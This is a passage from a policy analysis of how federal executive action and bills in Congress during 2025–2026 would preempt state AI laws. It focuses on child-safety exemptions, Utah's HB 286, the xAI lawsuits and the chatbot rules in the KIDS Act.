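The exemption limits only what the two advisers may propose. The order's sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list, broadband money, other grants and the two regulators contain no similar exemption, so the task force's instructions do not exclude laws relating to child safety. Congress can also ignore the advisers' recommendation and preempt those laws.

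Two further phrases weaken the exemption. Section 8(b) protects only "otherwise lawful" state laws, while the task force's job is to argue that state laws are unlawful. If the task force persuaded a court to strike down a chatbot law, the exemption would no longer protect that law. Under Section 9, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government. So if the advisers proposed overriding SB 243 anyway, neither California nor a bereaved parent could sue to enforce Section 8(b).

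The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse, warned supporters about this gap in its guide *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*. It called the belief that state child-safety laws were safe "not the full truth", because the exemption applies only to Section 8. The group asked supporters to write to the Attorney General, who decides which laws to challenge, and the Commerce Secretary, who decides which to list.

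The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves out the child-safety exemption, though it describes the lawsuits, the funding conditions and the plan for federal legislation. It also says the administration is committed to children's safety and cites the Take It Down Act.

The order may still threaten some child-safety laws less than its text allows. A Stanford post argued that, in practice, it spares state laws against AI-made images of child sexual abuse. This is plausible because federal law already bans much of the same material, and an administration that celebrates the Take It Down Act would gain little by defending people who make such images. It would also be awkward for the Justice Department to sue over a law that Trump, in Section 8(b), had told his advisers to leave in place.

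These reasons to expect restraint are weakest for chatbot laws like SB 243. Such laws put continuing duties on legitimate AI companies, which is what the administration objects to in state regulation generally, whereas a ban on child abuse images places little burden on them. Legislatures also have to decide whether to pass a bill before they know how much restraint federal officials will show, and Utah's faced that decision within two months.

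### Utah's "unfixable" bill

In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill addressed the risks of chatbots harming children and of catastrophe, which it defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

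The main duties fell on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that had trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. Each would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer would also need a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. This plan would have to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk that its chatbot would act toward a minor in ways that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress if a human did the same.

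The bill would have required companies to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the state could have sought penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers, but left the choice of safety measures to the companies. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reported that Fiefia told a committee the bill would not interfere with how companies developed AI and would only make them explain how they planned to protect children and the public, and report any incidents.

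A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On February 12, the White House sent a one-sentence memo opposing the bill to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) gives no legal argument and says the administration is "categorically opposed" to what it calls "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda."

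Officials had also spent about two weeks privately urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. A source cited in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) said the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy the official involved.

The House then set the bill aside at the request of its Republican majority leader and never held a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The legislative tracker BillTrack50 shows that on March 6 the House filed it with the bills that had not passed.

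Opponents of preemption took this as proof that the promise was empty. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way" (MacKenzie, *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*). ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents whose children died after online harms, called the bill "the bare minimum". In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican legislators also objected to officials pressing states to drop bills that would protect "constituents, including young people".

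Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reported a narrower defense from a White House official, who told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child-safety protections. The official did not address the memo. The statement may be literally true, since the memo expressed opposition without forbidding anything and HB 286 was only partly about children. Axios noted that the bill resembled California's law on safety disclosures by leading AI developers, which Sacks had criticized. Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, also connected the administration's concerns to national security rather than to chatbots. "I can understand some of the concerns," Schultz told reporters, according to Cabrera.

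The White House probably disliked the catastrophic-risk rules most. If they had been the only problem, officials could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection plan, which had its own section of the bill, and drop the rest. Calling the whole bill "unfixable" is hard to reconcile with a policy of leaving child safety to the states, but it is consistent with Sacks's narrower promise about generally applicable laws, because HB 286 regulated only AI.

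Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, provides a partial comparison. It would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human and crisis resources for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. It would also have banned content promoting suicide or self-harm in conversations with minors. The White House memo did not mention the bill. Cullimore, who had received the memo, sponsored it in the Senate, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it. It passed the House 68 to 1, according to the Better Utah Institute's vote record, but failed in the Senate on March 5.

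That history slightly supports the White House's account, since the memo targeted the bill about advanced models and left alone the bill that covered only chatbots. It is less clear why HB 438 failed. Some senators may have disliked the bill itself, and others may have been reluctant to pass any AI law after the White House had intervened, but a roll call doesn't record their reasons.

The pressure did not turn Republican states against AI regulation. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, criticized the intervention within days. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who sponsored a bill requiring chatbot safeguards against self-harm, told NPR that Congress "just takes too long" and that states would keep going. Fiefia suffered no obvious political damage. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill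 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that he won a June primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and then won the seat.

### The record in court

The administration first went to court over a law unrelated to child safety. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, in what appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

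The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* pointed out that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, although Trump had created it for this kind of case.

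Colorado then repealed the law, but a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled it out in July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). By June, the Associated Press had found no sign of lawsuits or withheld money under the order. That is consistent with the Colorado case if "lawsuits" means only those the government started, since in Colorado the government had joined a company's lawsuit.

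In August, the Justice Department came closer to opposing a child-safety law. Minnesota had banned websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" people in images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Only one legislator voted against the ban, which protects adults as well as children and can make a company liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI, whose Grok chatbot edits images, sued in late July on free-speech grounds.

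On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. The department cited Trump's December order and warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, and it endorsed the goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery.

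The department mainly objected that Minnesota's law went further than federal law, which requires a knowing act and, for images of adults, a lack of consent. Minnesota's law could cover an adult who altered a picture of themselves, or an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that some free-speech groups also thought the law too broad. The department's objections are serious, but they are mostly about adults. A ban limited to images of minors would have avoided many of them, though not the complaint that companies could be liable without knowing what users had done.

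The case is therefore a weak example of a broken promise, but it exposes a gap in Section 8(b), which does not explain how to classify the many laws that protect both children and adults. Minnesota described its law as focused on child pornography and revenge pornography, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). Even if Section 8(b) did explain how to classify such laws, it would not have stopped the department from filing.

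On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. Frank cited a study estimating that users of an AI image-editing tool on a social media site had made 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in the tool's first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to xAI's delay in suing, along with the lack of irreparable harm, and reports that xAI appealed the same day.

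States can also sue under general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, the option that Sacks's December 8 post most clearly left open. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* reports that eight state attorneys general did this on October 14, 2026, when they sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. These laws let a state seek penalties for what a company has already done, whereas HB 286 would have required OpenAI to publish a child protection plan and follow it before anyone was hurt.

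## The 2026 offers to trade state powers for a federal child-safety law

In 2025, supporters of preemption promised to leave state child-safety laws alone. In 2026, they also began offering federal child-safety laws in return for overriding state AI laws. This was a more serious offer than an exemption because child-safety groups had wanted such laws from Congress for years. But while an exemption preserves a state chatbot law because it protects children, a company can argue that the state law is redundant once a federal law protects children too.

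Some of the 2026 proposals would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while others covered how online platforms and chatbots treat minors. A state law like California's SB 243 could stay in force under one of these bills but not another.

### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of recommendations to Congress, which Trump's December order had called for and which has no legal force. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it recommends privacy protections and age verification for AI services that children are likely to use, along with tools for parents. It also calls for safeguards on AI platforms open to minors against sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, according to NTD's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*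 (2026).

In the framework, the White House urges Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" federal law (Haslett and Miller, 2026, *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress*). The word "undue" had already caused problems in the Cruz–Blackburn compromise. California could defend SB 243's crisis protocol on the grounds that the White House also wants safeguards against self-harm. A company could reply that Congress should set those safeguards in a single national law.

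EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) said child-safety legislation might move through Congress faster than preemption, which divides the parties. That prospect gave supporters of preemption a good reason to put the two in one bill.

Marsha Blackburn released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days before the framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, AI developers' liability and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Blackburn wanted to repeal Section 230.

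### The Great American AI Act and state laws on AI development

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies use or deploy the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

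Trahan's office said the draft would preempt several state laws, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office said the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

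In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft's definition of catastrophe is similar to the one in Utah's HB 286.

State companion chatbot laws would probably survive. SB 243 and New York's law put duties on chatbot operators that apply when people use the chatbots. A company might argue that SB 243 in effect regulates development, because the company has to retrain its model to stop it from producing sexual images for minors. But how a company chooses to comply with a law is different from what the law regulates, and the word "specifically" also weakens the argument. A law like HB 286 would be harder to classify, because it required developers of very large models to write child protection plans for their chatbots.

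The first objections came from general AI safety groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had already bought advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, called the draft a "generational mistake" that would make the existing minimum protections the federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than it would.

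Steinhauser was right that the draft offers children little, but it also appears to leave alone most of the state laws he had in mind, since they concern how companies deploy AI. The stronger objection is that states would have to defend those laws in court as rules about deployment.

### Blackburn's package

Six days later, Stan, citing Axios, reported that the White House was proposing a trade with senators. The trade would block state AI regulation for three years, and Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), age-verification rules, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses against unauthorized digital copies. Blackburn was leading the work on the text. In *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, Bernard (2026) cites a POLITICO report that the package would also include the App Store Accountability Act.

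Someone who opposed the 2025 moratorium could support this package without being inconsistent. When Blackburn withdrew from the compromise with Cruz, she said Congress had to pass laws like KOSA before it could block the states. The package would enact KOSA, and the NO FAKES Act overlaps heavily with the Tennessee voice-cloning law she had wanted to protect. States would lose their powers for three years rather than five or ten. If KOSA had no expiry date, children would keep its protections after the states got their powers back.

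Whether this is a good trade depends on which state laws the package would block, and the reports differ on that. Stan referred to state AI regulation in general, while Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* and POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* referred to "some" state AI laws. SB 243 would probably survive if the package blocked only laws on AI development. But if it blocked all state AI laws without an exemption, parents would lose the new chatbot laws in return for a federal law designed mainly for social media.

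Democratic senators who supported KOSA objected to giving up state powers in exchange for it. Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the bill with Blackburn, told reporters that preemption "should not be a part of it, period" and warned of a White House "alliance with big tech". Maria Cantwell saw no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy".

Free-speech groups objected to the child-safety laws for reasons they gave later that month in comments on the House's version of KOSA. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that companies that fear liability for teenage users will check everyone's age, using identity documents or face scans. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said that the government may pursue people who misuse a service but may not redesign the places where people speak.

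The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages, but some courts have applied a stricter test to other limits on minors' access to platforms and struck them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Age checks on general-purpose services are therefore more vulnerable to legal challenge than checks on pornography sites.

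These objections are hard to meet all at once. Dropping preemption would resolve Blumenthal's and Cantwell's objections, but the White House would lose what it wanted from the deal. Dropping KOSA's main duty on platforms would ease some free-speech concerns, but Blackburn had said that any bill must include that duty.

### The KIDS Act and its chatbot rules

The House then passed a child-safety package that did not include broad AI preemption. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, combines 14 proposals on social media, games, privacy, pornography and chatbots. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved an earlier version in March on a party-line vote. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, announced a compromise on June 22. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 votes to 117. Leaders used a fast-track procedure that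 requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill cleared that threshold by 11 votes.

The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), defines a chatbot as any conversational AI system sold or offered to consumers. This covers more products than SB 243, which is limited to companions. The bill's chatbot rules protect users whom the company knows, or should know, are under 17. For those users:

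- A chatbot may not claim to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist, unless that is true.
- The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks.
- It must provide details of a crisis hotline when the minor brings up suicide.
- It must have policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of continuous use.
- It must have reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

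The bill is stronger than SB 243 in one respect. California's rules for minors apply when the operator knows a user's age, whereas the federal rules would also apply when a reasonably careful company would have worked it out. The bill is weaker in other respects. It would treat 17-year-olds as adults, and it omits self-harm from the harms that a company's policies must address. It would require a company to show a suicidal teenager a hotline number, but unlike California's law, it would not require a protocol for preventing suicidal content.

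The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the KIDS Act. California's SB 243 also lets injured people sue. If the KIDS Act replaced SB 243, teenagers in California would lose important protections.

### How the preemption clause changed

Bernard writes that the earlier bill overrode state laws on similar subjects, while the new one leaves state laws in place if they are more protective. This fairly describes most of the package, but the change for chatbots was smaller.

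The version before the committee in March (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have overridden state laws on parental controls over teenagers' direct messages, market research about minors and the safeguards that game companies must provide. For chatbots, it would have overridden only state laws that conflicted with the federal rules, and it would have preserved state laws on torts, crimes and general consumer protection. The bill as first introduced, the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would even have overridden state laws requiring pornography sites to verify ages, which many Republican-led states had passed.

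Throughout these provisions, the June text overrides a state law "only to the extent that" the law conflicts with the federal one, and it lets states pass and enforce laws giving "greater protection to minors". The Congressional Research Service concluded that this would create a federal floor. It also found that the House-passed bill expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law.

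The added sentence matters because a conflict test alone leaves room for the argument that succeeded in *Geier*, the airbag case. Utah's failed companion chatbot bill, for example, would have required hourly reminders that the chatbot was not human, while the KIDS Act requires that notice only at the first interaction and on request. Under the March text, a company could have argued that Congress had deliberately chosen a lighter requirement and that Utah's rule would obstruct it. The June text makes this argument much weaker because it shows that Congress wanted to let states go further. *Geier* also involved a clause preserving state claims, but that clause did not specifically allow stricter state rules.

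The June clause also avoids a problem with the earlier exemptions, because a state would not have to prove that its law was about children to keep it. SB 243's crisis protocol, for example, protects adults as well, but that does not conflict with a federal rule for minors.

### What would happen to California's SB 1119

SB 1119, a follow-up to SB 243, is a useful test. The California Senate approved it 39–0 before a July hearing in the lower house, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's summary from September, says the bill would require operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children every year and undergo independent compliance audits.

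The KIDS Act's chatbot rules do not require an audit. A company could obey both laws by hiring an auditor, so California's audit requirement would be preempted only if it obstructed Congress's purpose. The company's best argument would be that Congress must have meant to spare chatbots from audits, because the KIDS Act requires independent audits of social media platforms. California could answer that the bill expressly allows greater protection for minors and that an outside check on child-safety measures provides it, and California would probably win.

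The audit would probably survive the Great American AI Act too, because the audit applies to companies operating chatbots rather than to model development. The text of Blackburn's package is unsettled. If the package blocked all state AI regulation, it would suspend the audit for three years unless it included an exemption.

### The missing duty of care

The most heated argument over the KIDS Act concerns social media rather than chatbots. The Senate's version of KOSA would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to use reasonable care in designing features such as endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations to prevent and mitigate specified harms to minors. These harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

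The House version requires platforms to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial harm from deception. It says this requirement does not impose a duty of care. A platform could meet the requirement even if its recommendations worsened a teenager's eating disorder. The bill does regulate design by requiring safety settings for minors to default to the most protective level.

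Guthrie called the bill "an important milestone — not a finish line". Pallone acknowledged that some parents wanted Congress to go further, but told the House that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could still pass their own duties of care. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thought the preemption "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. The sponsors were choosing between some federal protection now, which states could add to, and waiting for the Senate's version.

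Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected that reasoning. In their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), they called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" that would maintain the status quo. They had reason to think they could get more, since the Senate had passed KOSA 91–3 in 2024 and their current bill had 75 co-sponsors. But the House refused to vote on KOSA then, which shows that Senate support is not enough.

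Parents and advocacy groups also objected to the bill, White reported in *US House passes the KIDS Act*. At a briefing organized by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the law professor Mary Graw Leary argued that the bill would help social media companies defend themselves against lawsuits over harm to children. Cantwell said its preemption language would have prevented landmark California cases against social media companies.

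Cantwell's claim is hard to reconcile with a bill that expressly preserves tort and product liability law. Leary's concern is more plausible. A platform could argue that Congress considered a duty of care and left it out, so a judge should not create one. The judge could reply that the bill provides only that its own requirement creates no such duty, which leaves state law as it was. But families would have to win this argument, which they do not have to make now.

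Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who voted against the bill, similarly said in *Rep. Roy Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Representative Chip Roy, 2026) that companies could use it to challenge stronger state laws like those in Texas, "leaving states to spend years defending their laws in court". He also objected that companies could bypass parents when communicating with teenagers.

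The March text let parents control who could message their teenagers, while the June text gave most of those controls to the teenagers. If Texas required parental control, a company could argue that the requirement conflicted with Congress's choice to give teenagers that control. Texas would answer that parental control protects minors better, but people disagree about whether it does. The Congressional Research Service thought states could probably give parents further controls, though it said only that such laws "may be enforceable".

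State attorneys general had opposed the March version. In a letter posted by the Hawaii Attorney General (2026), they supported the Senate's KOSA and said the House bill had a "gaping enforcement loophole" for chat functions "incidental" to a service's main purpose. Mondaq counted 44 signatories. The June compromise addressed many of their objections to preemption but kept the exception for incidental chat. A social network could therefore argue that the chatbot rules don't cover the AI characters built into its app.

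### Congress in late 2026

The KIDS Act and AI preemption remained politically connected even though the House had kept them in separate bills. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, wrote that the compromise came with expectations of White House support, possibly in exchange for later support for preemptive AI legislation. The federal floor in the KIDS Act would not limit such a bill, so Congress could still override the state chatbot laws that the KIDS Act preserved.

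By mid-September, no AI bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were writing a bill with Cruz's help but had not released its details. Cruz was also considering a committee session on AI legislation and said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Cantwell still opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

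Trump dismissed warnings about the dangers of AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This made a broad bargain on AI development less likely, because Democrats were unlikely to give up state laws without the strong federal rules he was now arguing against. His comments were about advanced AI rather than child safety, so they did not rule out Blackburn's package.

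States meanwhile kept legislating, as SB 1119 shows. Every new state law gives companies another reason to want a national rule and adds to the laws that the states' defenders could lose to preemption.

The annual defense bill offers another route to preemption. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The bill was still pending on November 17, when the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to keep it free of provisions that would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). That dispute was about exporting AI chips, not about state laws. Negotiators could still add preemption late in the process, as House leaders considered doing in 2025, but they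 would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.
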